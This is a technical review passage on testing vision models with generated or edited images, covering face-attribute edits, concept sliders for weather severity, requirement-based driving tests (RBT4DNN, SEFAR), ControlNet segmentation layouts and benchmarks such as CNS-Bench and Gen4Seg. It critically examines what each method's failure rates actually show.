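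Deciding how grey the hair should become is harder. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and labels alone cannot determine the correct edited image, and that even adding a full causal diagram is not guaranteed to be enough. This result differs from the impossibility theorem for disentanglement because it holds even when labels are available. Pan and Bareinboim's method preserves the features the user chooses to protect, so the user has to know which features to choose.

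Testers of street scenes face the same choice with a "night" control. If they orthogonalise it against headlights, they get dark streets where cars drive without lights. Failures on such images are weak evidence about ordinary nights, when roads normally have headlights. But to find out whether the darkness or the glare of the headlights causes a failure, testers need dark scenes both with and without headlights. Which directions they should hold fixed depends on the condition they intend to state.

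### Perception as ground truth

A generated face has no real age or gender, so Balakrishnan and colleagues define each attribute as what a casual observer would report. The observers were fairly consistent, and for most attributes the ratings of a single image typically had a standard deviation of about a tenth of the scale. However, observers can share a bias. If they and the classifier both take a short-haired woman for a man, the experiment will not show an error. This is less of a problem for a pedestrian detector because people will usually agree on whether a pedestrian is there, although annotators may miss one in glare or darkness.

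Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project raised another objection in VentureBeat's *Researchers propose problematic method of using synthetic faces to test algorithms*. She argued that race is more than skin colour, and that a generator trained mostly on white faces may not reproduce other features that are more common on Black faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGAN2 tends to produce white faces. Their result therefore concerns skin colour as this generator renders it, and classifiers could still do worse on photographs of real Black women for reasons the generated images don't capture.

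### From gender classification to face recognition

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, 2023) applied the approach to systems that decide whether two images show the same person. They started from 100 random faces, turned each into six versions (male and female; white, Black and East Asian), and varied pose, lighting, age and expression. This gave 10,200 images, which they combined into 48,000 pairs. People provided 555,000 ratings, including judgments of whether each pair seemed to show the same person.

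Liang and colleagues controlled pose through an explicit setting in the generator, EG3D, and lighting through a separate network. Both controls are more precise than latent directions, so the team did not ask people to check them. For gender, race, age and expression, they fitted latent directions to 100,000 generated faces with labels from classifiers, the shortcut that the 2020 study had generally avoided because of its risks. They relied on people to select good starting faces and to check the finished images.

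All three recognition systems had their lowest error rates on white faces. This is compatible with the 2020 finding that skin colour had a negligible effect, because the task is different and the race directions change the shape of the face as well as its colour. It also fits O'Sullivan's point that changing skin colour alone is a poor test of racial bias. The systems were more sensitive to pose and expression than to age and lighting, but this comparison depends on how far the testers move each control, and 30 degrees of head rotation has no natural equivalent in years of age.

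Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can produce artefacts or change other attributes, especially when several attributes change at once. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), which reuses their face images for a causal analysis, cites the human ratings as evidence that the edits work equally well in all demographic groups. The ratings support this only for the attributes that people rated, so an unrated side effect like the earrings might still appear in one group and not in another.

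### How well later edits isolate an attribute

*CounterFace* (2024) measures how often edits go wrong. Its program generates pairs of faces that should differ in one attribute, and uses automatic checks to reject pairs with artefacts or unwanted changes. People then judged 1,583 of the accepted pairs. The identity stayed the same in 96.9%, but only 84% met all the requirements for a matched pair, so roughly one pair in six was faulty even after filtering. If a detector under test fails on one image of a pair in 5% of cases, the faulty pairs alone could account for all of these failures.

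Editing real photographs instead of generating whole faces can still change attributes other than the intended one. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) restricts its edits to the face and keeps the rest of the scene, but the edits may still change apparent age, expression, hair or collar. The paper therefore presents its results as differences under one editing procedure, not as strictly causal effects. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) edits images with a diffusion model that stores pose, layout and texture in a separate code. The paper reports this separation as an empirical finding, not a guarantee.

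Researchers can also test an attribution on real photographs, without the generator. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, studied why face recognition is less accurate for women. They selected photographs so that hairstyles covered the face to a similar extent for men and women, and the gap largely disappeared. The result held for two recognition systems and for both white and African-American faces.

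This supports the idea that hair can account for errors that look like an effect of gender, and the test doesn't rely on a latent direction that might also change other attributes. Selecting photographs is still imperfect, because men and women with matching hairstyles may differ in other ways. But a generator's side effects and a photograph collection's correlations have different origins, so an attribute that matters in both tests is a much stronger candidate for a cause. A tester who suspects low sun could make the same comparison with recorded drives if they include enough pedestrians in low sun wearing both light and dark clothing.

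## Semantic attributes specified in words

Testers name a latent direction only after the search has found it, if they can name it at all. They can also search over controls that have names from the start, such as "eyeglasses", "heavy snow" or "green truck". Luo and colleagues did this by converting phrases into StyleGAN directions, but many newer generators accept the attribute or phrase directly as input. Each failure found this way comes with a description, but the generated image may not match it.

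### Optimising attributes one photograph at a time

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) searches over named attributes of faces. It uses AttGAN and the similar Fader Networks, which take a photograph and a short list of numbers, one per attribute, and redraw the face to match. The photograph serves as the residual variation z, and the list is the control c. The search backpropagates the gradient of a gender classifier's output through the generator and adjusts the list until the classifier's prediction changes.

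The classifier was right on 99.7% of ordinary test photographs. On 500 of them, its accuracy fell to 52% when the program could change only eyeglasses, and to 1% when it could change age, chubbiness and pale skin together. The classifier was still right on 81% when the team instead drew ten random settings of the same three attributes for each photograph and kept the worst.

Nearly every photograph therefore had some setting that fooled the classifier, but no broad range of settings fooled it on all of them. Any range that did could cover only about 2% of the possible settings, because the ten random draws would have hit a larger one more often. Joshi and colleagues optimised the settings for each photograph separately, so they found individual settings, one per photograph, rather than a triggering condition.

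The attribute names can also mislead, because changing one attribute may change others. In one example, the program put glasses on a woman and the classifier called her a man. The glasses themselves may have caused the error, but the edit may also have made her face look more male, as Shen and colleagues found with the eyeglasses direction in another face generator. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that semantic attributes cannot be perfectly separated in practice.

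### Sliders that add a severity

Snow, rain and fog come in degrees, and a safety analysis has to say how much fog is too much. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a test for image classifiers in which such conditions increase gradually. Their method builds on concept sliders, an earlier technique for adjusting how strongly a diffusion model expresses an idea:

1. Take a text-to-image diffusion model and two phrases, such as "red fox" and "red fox in heavy snow".
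2. Train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter, the model should respond to "red fox" alone roughly as the original model would if it combined its noise predictions for both phrases.
3. Add the adapter to the model's weights θ with an adjustable strength s, so that the new weights are θ + s·θ_adapter.
4. Generate images from the same starting noise with s at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Leave the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which largely determine the layout.

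The team did this for 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for 14 changes. Six of these were conditions such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight were styles such as cartoons and paintings. Each combination of class and change needed its own adapter, so they trained 1,400.

A strong slider can change a fox until it is no longer recognizable as one, so Dünkel and colleagues filter out such images with four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the image with a phrase, and two compare the image's features with those of the version at s = 0. The filter removes an image if at least two checks flag it. On a labelled set, it removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the class and 12% of those that did. A filter using only CLIP and phrases removed 90% and 36%, respectively. The valid images that a filter removes tend to be the difficult ones, so losing them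 makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Of 420,000 generated images, 192,168 remained after filtering, and people who checked 300 of these found three that did not show the class.

For each image, the failure point is the lowest strength at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. Averaged over all 14 changes, a ResNet-50 was right on 91% of images at strength 0, 89% at 1, 80% at 2 and 72% at 2.5. Snow caused failures gradually, while many failures on cartoons began near strength 1.5. The team suggests that classifiers may start to answer "comic book", an ImageNet class that arguably describes the picture correctly.

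The best classifier sometimes depended on the severity. For the painting style, one vision transformer did better than its competitors at low severity and worse at high severity. A test with a single "painting" setting would have found only one of these results.

### Does slider strength measure anything?

The strength s multiplies a set of network weights and has no unit. Raising it usually adds snow, but not always. When Dünkel and colleagues raised s by 0.5, CLIP's score for the intended change rose in only 73% of cases. People could clearly see the change in 24% of images at strength 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. A correct answer at strength 1 is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier handles snow, because most of those images do not clearly show any. Since each class has its own adapter, strength 2 may produce more snow around a fox than around a school bus.

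The team also compared the sliders with real weather, using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object under unusual conditions. A ResNet-50 trained on this collection correctly classified 70.3% of 273 photographs with snow, 66.2% of 74 with rain and 62.5% of 24 with fog. On generated weather, its accuracy stayed near 95% up to strength 1.5 and remained above the real-weather figures at every setting, even strength 3.

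Dünkel and colleagues think this is because the real photographs are harder in other ways, such as poor image quality. The slider's weather may also be milder than real weather, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Dünkel and colleagues also acknowledge that a failure may not be due to the intended change alone, because CLIP's training data link that change with other things.

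A failure point thus supports a statement about order, such as "this classifier fails on this image at a lower strength than that one". A statement like "fails when visibility is below 80 metres" requires calibrating each slider separately, for example by having people match generated fog to photographs taken at known visibilities. If they disagreed about the matches, the slider would not have a usable scale.

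### Requirements as prompts

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses words to describe whole driving situations. One of its requirements, based on Virginia's traffic law, is that a driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The "if" part, called the precondition, becomes the prompt for the image generator. The rest, called the postcondition, becomes the oracle, so nobody has to label the images.

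An ordinary text-to-image model did not produce suitable pictures from these prompts. Some cars drove in the wrong direction, and the camera angle varied. The team therefore fine-tuned a separate model for each requirement, using images from the CARLA simulator that met the precondition. They also fine-tuned a model for each requirement about handwritten digits and faces. According to classifiers trained to recognise the individual phrases, the generated images met their preconditions 91.9% of the time across 19 requirements, and 82.3% for the seven driving requirements.

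Under one requirement, the network must accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. It appeared to fail on 11.3% of the generated images. The researchers checked 30 of these images and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the network had been right not to accelerate. They suspected that the generator had not learned the distance, so they fine-tuned the generator again without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead. The network then appeared to fail on one image in 1,000, and that image also did not meet the precondition.

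Another requirement is that the network must slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The failing images did show a red light, but it was so far down the road that braking may not yet be necessary. The generator had followed the precondition, which was worded too vaguely. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance, such as 25 metres. An automatic check of the precondition would not have revealed this problem, because the images satisfied the precondition.

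### SEFAR: editing one feature at a time

These tests can show that a network violates a requirement in some scenes, but not which other features of those scenes matter. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such features by editing images on which the network already meets the requirement. The edits change only features that the precondition does not mention, so the network should still meet the requirement. For example, a network that does not accelerate when a black car is 8 metres ahead should also not accelerate when the car is green.

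Users list the features in trees. For the vehicle in front, the first branches are type and colour. Type divides into truck, bus and sedan, of which only one can apply, while colour divides into black, green and blue, which can occur together. A list can also contain an open slot, written as an underscore, for features that nobody thought of. The search then works down the tree:

1. Choose a feature, starting at the top.
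2. Tell an image-editing model to change this feature and nothing else. Make ten edits of each of 100 images.
3. Run the network on the 1,000 results and keep the images that violate the postcondition.
4. Show a vision-language model each of these images next to its original. Ask which of the listed sub-features changed, and then what else changed about the feature.
5. Group descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and keep the largest groups.
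6. Repeat from step 2 with the features these groups describe.

The open slot for the vehicle's colour produced teal, which was not in the original tree, and SEFAR added it as a separate feature. But the slot only covers features of something already in a tree, so a search over the vehicle in front would not find a problem with wet roads.

Step 4 covers only failures, so a colour may be the most common among them just because the editing model uses it often. Blue appeared in 69% of the image pairs in one analysis, but in separate tests it caused failures less than a third as often as green. Repeating step 2 corrects for this by producing 1,000 new images for the named feature and measuring its failure rate.

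Mozumder and colleagues found that the edits preserved the preconditions in 93.4% of images on average. The figure was 91.3% for driving images, 95.5% for images from an experimental NASA rover and 99.7% for photographs of Mars. It was lowest, at 71.4%, when the editing model changed the density of trees in scenes with a green light, although inspection suggested that the classifiers were rejecting valid images.

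This check covers only the features in the precondition, but an edit might also change other things. Turning a sedan into a truck also makes the vehicle bigger and may bring its rear closer to the camera. The vision-language model in step 4 answers questions only about the edited feature, so it could miss a change elsewhere in the image. A failure rate for "truck" therefore includes the effects of all the changes the editing model makes when asked for a truck.

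### Do combined features make failures more likely?

When a vehicle was close ahead in the same lane, making it green led the network to accelerate in 39.7% of images, making it blue in 11.3%, turning it into a truck in 10.5%, and turning it into a green truck in 25.5%. Another requirement was that the network must not steer left when it is in the leftmost lane and outside an intersection. Changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of images, changing a traffic-light pole in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

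Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the network's weakness. To test this, one needs to know what would happen if the two changes acted independently. An image would then pass only if it survived both, so the expected joint failure rate is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

| Combined edit | First alone | Second alone | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green + truck | 39.7% | 10.5% | 46.0% | 25.5% |
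| Lighting + traffic-light pole | 29.1% | 26.7% | 48.0% | 51.3% |

The lighting and the pole act almost independently. The difference of 3.3 percentage points is about 1.5 times its standard error if all 1,000 images are treated as independent, but they come from only 100 originals, so they are not. The joint rate is higher than either separate rate simply because there are two ways to fail.

The calculation also assumes that all original images are equally easy to disturb. If the images that fail under new lighting are mostly the ones that fail with a changed pole, independent effects within each image would produce fewer than 48% joint failures, and the observed rate could reflect a real interaction. Separate counts for each of the 100 originals would show whether it does.

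Combining "green" with "truck" causes fewer failures than "green" alone. The network may recognise a truck as an obstacle even when it is green, or the editing model may use a different green for trucks than for cars. Either way, the evidence suggests that the triggering condition is green vehicles, especially those that are not trucks, so "green truck" would be the wrong condition to record.

### Failures that the names do not explain

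When the editing model could change the whole background, the network met the requirement not to steer left from the leftmost lane in only 9.7% of images. When the lighting and the pole were changed together, it met the requirement in 48.7%. If background changes act independently, all the others would have to cause failures in about 80% of images by themselves to explain the difference. No named feature came close to that rate. Sky light and buildings together caused failures in 40.8% of images, and most single features caused far fewer.

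The results for the other driving requirements suggest what may be going on. All seven use the same network, and the team tried background changes on each of them:

| The network must | Failures after background changes |
|---|---|
| not accelerate (vehicle close ahead) | 0% |
| decelerate (red or yellow light) | 0% |
| accelerate (green light, road clear) | 63.7% |
| not steer right (rightmost lane) | 0% |
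| not steer right (vehicle to the right) | 0% |
| not steer left (leftmost lane) | 90.3% |
| not steer left (vehicle to the left) | 85.6% |

One general shift in the network's output would produce this whole pattern. If a changed background makes the network accelerate less and steer further left, it will violate exactly the three requirements that it did violate. The shift may also be small, because the postconditions in RBT4DNN count any steering value on the wrong side of zero as a violation, whether it means a slight drift to the left or a swerve into oncoming traffic.

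This would explain why the search found so few strong named causes. Many unrelated background changes might each shift the steering slightly and together make it cross zero. Traces that the editing model leaves in the picture could also contribute, but they can't be the main cause, since editing single features usually did little harm. Testers could check both explanations by asking for an edit with no visible effect and by recording how far the steering moves, not just whether it crosses zero.

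Editing the traffic-light pole may also make the scene look like an intersection, where such poles usually stand and the requirement doesn't apply. Mozumder and colleagues have experts choose features that don't interfere with the precondition, but a feature that the search discovers by itself hasn't been vetted this way.

### What a word leaves open

Kim and colleagues' rule for car colours used a range of red values, which was exact but impossible to apply to a photograph. Anyone can look for "green" cars, but the word covers everything from lime to nearly black, and people disagree about where green ends and teal begins. The 39.7% is an average over the greens that the editing model tends to produce. If the network fails mostly on dark greens, the rate for green cars on real roads could be much higher or lower.

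"Lighting" is even vaguer because it doesn't say whether the scene became brighter or darker. On the Mars images, "strong winds" caused no failures in a network that detects big rocks, while "dust storm" caused 2.4%. But a still picture shows wind only through its effects, such as blowing dust, so there may have been no failures only because the edits changed little.

In a scene with several objects, the generator also has to attach each descriptive word to the right object, which researchers call attribute binding. According to *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025), a model prompted for several similar objects with different attributes may draw too few of them, swap their attributes, or give them all the same one. If a tester requests one pedestrian in a dark coat and another in a reflective vest, but the generator puts both in dark coats, a pedestrian the perception system misses may be the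 one who was supposed to be easy to see.

Recent models make fewer of these mistakes. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about whether generated images matched their prompts. On prompts that test attribute binding, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.97, Qwen-Image-2512 0.90 and GLM-Image 0.87. These scores are averages over individual questions, with about nine questions per prompt. If errors were independent, roughly 76% of images would be correct in every detail at a score of 0.97, but only about 29% at 0.87. Errors probably cluster in difficult images, so the true shares should be higher.

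The remaining errors affect the kinds of prompts a tester is likely to write. When asked for a white tennis ball, GPT-Image-2 drew the usual yellow-green one. When asked for a picture of five musicians with specified instruments, even the best models mixed up or left out some of them. Triggering conditions are often unusual combinations, so a generator that draws the usual one instead will make the system under test look safer than it is.

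Colours and shapes are harder to control in crowded scenes. *SANEval* (2026) breaks down models' scores by the number of objects in the prompt. For GPT Image 1, an older model, the score for colours fell from 0.62 with one object to 0.45 with more than ten, and the score for shapes fell from 0.41 to 0.10. Street scenes can easily contain more than ten objects.

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of such errors, adds counting, spatial relations and negation to the list of weaknesses. It attributes them partly to training captions, which rarely mention what is absent from a picture. The RBT4DNN generator got the precondition "no vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane" wrong, which is unsurprising because it combines negation, distance and position.

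CLIP is a poor way for testers to detect these errors. *WeGenBench* shows that a CLIP-based score stays high even when two objects have swapped colours, because everything the prompt mentions is still in the picture. Asking separate questions about the image, such as "Is the pedestrian on the left wearing a dark coat?", works better, provided that people check a sample of the answers.

Editing an existing image, as SEFAR does, creates fewer opportunities for binding errors than generating the whole scene from a prompt. Confining the edit to one region with a mask, or combining the prompt with a fixed pose for each pedestrian, reduces them further. Neither method defines "dark" more exactly, so the tester still has to decide how dark a coat must be to count, and show annotators examples of coats that count and coats that don't.

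## Segmentation layouts as search parameters

A tester can prompt an image generator for a pedestrian behind a parked van, but has little control over how large the pedestrian appears or how much of her the van hides. A segmentation map sets both before the image is generated, so a search over maps can vary sizes, positions and overlaps that are hard to specify in a prompt. When a map leads to a perception failure, the tester still has to describe the triggering condition in terms of the street scene.

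### How ControlNet adds a map to a diffusion model

An ordinary text-to-image model doesn't accept a map as input. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced ControlNet, which adds this ability without changing the original model's weights:

1. Take a block of the trained model, a group of layers that turns an input x into an output F(x; Θ), and freeze its weights Θ.
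2. Make a copy of the block with its own weights Θ_c, which training can change.
3. Convert the map into a grid of features c and add it to the copy's input through a small connecting layer, Z₁.
4. Add the copy's output to the frozen block's output through another connecting layer, Z₂.
5. Set all the weights and constants in Z₁ and Z₂ to zero, then train on images paired with their maps.

The new output of the block is:

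y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

At the start of training, Z₂ outputs zero, so y = F(x; Θ) and the model generates the same images as before. It can still learn, because the first update to Z₂ depends on the copy's output, which isn't zero. Once Z₂ has nonzero weights, the training signal also reaches the copy and Z₁.

For Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, Zhang and colleagues copied the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block. They also left out half of the text prompts during training so that the network would learn to recognise content from the map alone. The model began to follow the map suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps. The images looked good throughout training, even before this point, so image quality is not evidence that a generator follows its map.

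### What a map fixes and what it leaves open

A region labelled "person" fixes a class, an outline and a position. The prompt and the residual noise z determine the lighting, the person's identity, and the material and colour of their coat. The layout also leaves some geometry undetermined. A car's outline may fit both its front and its back, and two overlapping pedestrians form a single region unless each object has its own number in the map.

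People can read a map easily, and anyone can see that a car covers half of a pedestrian. But a map of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 entries, and no other street will match all of them. One failing map is therefore a single point, much like one failing latent code. To find a condition, the search has to vary a few summaries of the map instead:

- the size of an object, for example its height in pixels
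- its position, for example the point where a pedestrian's feet touch the ground
- its occluded share, which is the fraction of its full outline that other objects hide

The tester has to record the occluded share while composing the scene, since the finished map contains only the visible part of each object.

Many segmentation maps have the same summaries. If the search sets the occluded share to 60%, a program still has to choose the street, the other objects and the pedestrian's shape. The residual variation includes these choices as well as z, so the tester has to redraw both. Redrawing z alone tests only whether the failure recurs in one layout.

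### One height in pixels, two distances

Summaries in pixels don't translate directly into conditions on the road. In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, an object's distance is:

distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a pedestrian appears 30 pixels tall. A 1.7-metre adult is then 1,000 × 1.7 / 30 ≈ 57 metres away, while a 1-metre child is about 33 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers these distances in 4.1 and 2.4 seconds. "The detector misses pedestrians under 30 pixels" thus describes two situations, and the car has much less time to brake for the child.

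A tester can tell the adult from the child by the position of their feet. On a flat road, the number of pixels between the horizon and the feet is the focal length in pixels times the camera's height, divided by the person's distance. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, this is about 26 pixels for the adult and 45 for the child. A tester who sets both the person's height in pixels and the position of the feet therefore also fixes the person's distance and real height. The generator must also draw a child rather than a small adult, which the class "person" doesn't guarantee. A depth map specifies distance more directly, even if it covers only the people in the scene.

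Resizing the image also changes the focal length in pixels. At half the resolution, the focal length is 500 pixels, and an adult who is 30 pixels tall is only 28 metres away. A condition stated in pixels is incomplete unless it specifies the camera and the image size.

### Placing cars in a scene

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, control a car's outline and position by building the image in stages. The name stands for the stages:

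1. Segment: cut a car out of a photograph.
2. Control: extract the car's edges and have a ControlNet redraw it in a chosen colour.
3. Rotate: generate a view of the car from a chosen angle with another network, then scale and place it.
4. Outpaint: generate the surroundings from a prompt.
5. Detect: run the object detector on the result.

The detector FCOS classified a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images when the car was rotated to −80°, but recognised it as a car in all 16 at −70°. It also classified a purple SUV on a beach as a bus in all 16 images, and making the SUV larger corrected 13 of those errors.

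In the tests with realistic backgrounds, Boreiko and colleagues kept one picture of the car and redrew only its surroundings. The 16 suitcase errors therefore show that the failure hardly depends on the background, but they don't show that FCOS would fail on other purple coupes at −80°. Rotating the car to −70° also produced a new picture of it, so a flaw in the first picture, rather than the angle, could explain the different result.

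Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator did not cause FCOS's errors, because other detectors did much better on the same images. On the suitcase images, one detector failed 25% of the time and another never failed. These results are good evidence that the images show a recognisable car, but FCOS may still have reacted to an artefact that the others ignored.

They did redraw the car on plain backgrounds. A version of Faster R-CNN failed on every image of a small sports car at −50° on grey, whatever the car's colour, usually detecting an aeroplane instead. A larger detector made no errors on these images. These failures are better evidence of a repeatable weakness, but they don't show that it occurs in street scenes.

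SCROD can place only one car, in the centre of the image. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) presents its successor, BEV2EGO, which starts from a plan of the road seen from above. The tester places cars on the plan, and a pinhole camera model calculates their position and size in the image. The search parameters are now positions on the road instead of in the image, which avoids the ambiguity between a small, near object and a large, distant one. The program also corrects the viewing angle, because moving a car sideways changes which side of it the camera sees.

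Boreiko and colleagues generated nine images for each of 1,200 scenes with two cars close together and scored the detector by the median, so that one odd image would not count as a systematic error. In one example, a small increase in overlap reduced a detector's confidence in the rear car from 32% to 0%. To state this as a triggering condition, a tester would have to find how much of the rear car must be hidden for the confidence to drop in most scenes.

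### Changing the weather while keeping the layout

A fixed map can also help isolate a condition unrelated to layout. Night photographs probably show fewer pedestrians than daytime ones, so comparing the two confounds darkness with the number of pedestrians. A generator that redraws a daytime map as a night scene keeps the pedestrians where they were.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tests 40 models that produce a segmentation map from an image. All 40 were trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of European street photographs. The team trained a ControlNet on the same collection, then generated test images by combining the collection's segmentation maps with prompts that added "fog", "rain", "snow", "night" or "India". Each map also served as the correct answer for the image generated from it.

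The usual score for such models is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. The mean over all classes is called mIoU. Loiseau and colleagues calculated how well each model's mIoU on generated images predicted its mIoU on real photographs of the same condition:

| Condition | Correlation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Correlation, larger SDXL model |
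|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Ordinary Cityscapes photographs predicted performance in real fog about as well (correlation 0.78) as the smaller generator's foggy images did. At night, the correlation for generated images was more than twice that for ordinary photographs.

These results support using generated images to rank models, as Loiseau and colleagues recommend. They don't support using the images to estimate a failure rate, because the correlation would be just as high if every model scored 20 points better on generated rain than on real rain. Correlations for single classes were generally lower. For people, they ranged from 0.52 in rain to 0.86 in India, and for riders from 0.16 in India to 0.55 at night. A claim about pedestrians in rain therefore has weaker support than the overall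 correlation of 0.86 suggests.

The method also assumes that the map stays correct when the weather changes. Snow can hide the edge of a pavement, but the map still contains that edge, and a model that misses it gets a lower score. Loiseau and colleagues point out that the annotators of the real snow photographs also used clear-weather images to label what the snow covered. A safety engineer has to decide whether missing an invisible edge should count as a failure.

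In another experiment, the team painted unfamiliar objects, such as sofas and elephants, into street photographs, along with cars, which the models had been trained to recognize. The models responded to the painted cars much as they did to real ones, so their unusual responses to the sofas and elephants were probably not due to traces of the painting. Few other tests with edited images include this check.

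### Editing photographs inside their outlines

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Gen4Seg, which edits real photographs instead of generating whole scenes. It changes the colour or material of one object, or the weather or style of the whole image, while a ControlNet keeps the outlines in place so that the existing labels still apply. It can also shrink or move an object, in which case it transforms the label to match and fills the gap with generated background.

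The team edited photographs from the Pascal VOC and COCO collections and tested 13 segmentation models. To measure how much the process itself lowered the models' performance, they also passed the photographs through the diffusion model without changing their descriptions.

| Average mIoU | Pascal | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance: no change | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| Colour | 80.5% | 41.9% |
| Material | 60.0% | 39.2% |
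| Weather | 79.6% | 37.5% |
| Style | 76.2% | 35.6% |
| Geometry: original photographs | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Size 0.2 | 71.3% | 21.8% |
| Size 0.4 | 69.7% | 20.1% |
| Position 0.2 | 70.9% | 22.4% |
| Position 0.4 | 69.5% | 21.6% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are more vulnerable to changes in material than to any other appearance change. That is clearly true for the Pascal images, but on the COCO images, changes in weather and style lowered the average score more than changes in material did.

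The smaller geometry effects are hard to interpret. Passing a Pascal photograph through the diffusion model without any intended change lowered the score by 1.2 points on average, and shrinking an object by the smallest amount lowered it by 1.5. The geometry edits repaint only part of the image, so the repainting itself may lower the score by less than 1.2 points, but the study has no matching baseline for them.

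The meaning of the size values is also unclear. The paper describes smaller values as stronger reductions, but its supplement calls 0.6 and 0.8 more extreme, and scores fall as the values rise. For the five models tested at these values, the average score on Pascal images was 74.1% for the originals, 71.4% at 0.4, 36.0% at 0.6 and 16.5% at 0.8. The sharp drop after 0.4 may reflect a size threshold, or it may arise because a stronger reduction leaves a bigger gap for the generator to fill. A shrunken car also differs from a distant one, which would appear higher up the road as well as smaller, so "fails on distant cars" would be the wrong condition to record.

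### Edits leakage

When a text-guided editor changes the colour of an object, nearby background details often change too. Yin and colleagues call this "edits leakage". They trace it to the model's attention maps, which link each word of the prompt to a part of the image but locate objects only roughly. If a segmentation model then fails, the altered background may be the reason.

Gen4Seg deals with this in two ways. It adjusts the image code at each denoising step so that attention for the edited word falls inside the object's mask M, which is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. It then restores everything outside:

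new code = M × edited code + (1 − M) × original code

Together with ControlNet, these steps reduced a measure of unwanted structural change from 0.052 to 0.005. However, the steps work on the compressed code, where each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels in Stable Diffusion. The 30-pixel pedestrian from the pinhole example is less than four cells tall, so the mask can follow her outline only roughly.

A mask can't stop an edit to one of an object's attributes from changing another. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing*, an earlier version of the work, that changing an object's material to wood sometimes also turned it brown. The 2026 version still lists this as a limitation. If a model fails on the wooden object, the cause may be the material, the colour or both.

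In the earlier results, changing objects to violet, pink or several colours lowered the average score by 8 to 12 points, while changing them to wood lowered it by 20. Wood's brown colour alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop, although the study did not test brown separately. A tester could do so by adding brown objects in their original material and wooden objects painted in other colours.

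The edit may also change what the object is. In the 2026 study, the instructions for material edits give "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example, and one of the resulting prompts asks for a wooden model of an aeroplane. The label remains "cat" or "aeroplane", so a tested model that rejects the label loses points even though its answer is defensible. Such cases may explain some of the large drop for material edits.

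These benchmarks provide little evidence about pedestrian detection. Diffusion models had trouble with faces, so Yin and colleagues removed images of people and animals facing the camera.

### How closely the image follows the map

Testers can measure condition fidelity by extracting a new map from the generated image and comparing it with the one they supplied. Zhang and colleagues did this for ControlNet with the segmentation model OneFormer and found an IoU of 0.35 on generated images, compared with 0.58 on real photographs with human labels. OneFormer makes mistakes even on real photographs, so 0.35 understates how well the generated images follow their maps. The gap between the scores still suggests that the images deviate considerably.

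With *PixelControl*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such deviations. Their generator works directly on pixels, which avoids losing detail in a compressed code. It also strengthens the control signal near edges in the map, and its training penalises differences between structures extracted from the generated image and from the reference photograph.

| Fidelity measure | ControlNet | Best earlier method | PixelControl |
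|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth error (lower is better) | 0.4514 | 0.1949 | 0.1434 |
| Segmentation boundary score (higher is better) | 0.3558 | 0.5061 | 0.6973 |
| Boundary score, small and medium objects | 0.2985 | 0.4728 | 0.6409 |

The depth error is the average difference relative to the value in the control map. The boundary score combines the share of extracted boundary pixels that are correct with the share of requested boundary pixels that appear. This score can reach 1 here because Lin and colleagues used the same program to make the control maps from photographs and to extract maps from the results. If the same models guided the training and measured the outcome, part of the improvement may be specific to those models.

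Even at a score of 0.6973, many boundaries are in the wrong place, and this matters most for small objects. Suppose a pedestrian is a rectangle 30 pixels tall and 10 wide in the map, and the generator draws her two pixels too small on every side, so that she measures 26 by 6 in the image. A segmentation model that labels exactly the pixels she occupies in the image gets an IoU of only 156/300 = 0.52, because the tester compares its output with the map. For a pedestrian ten times as tall and wide, the same two-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.95. The tester may therefore report that the model fails on small pedestrians when the error is the generator's.

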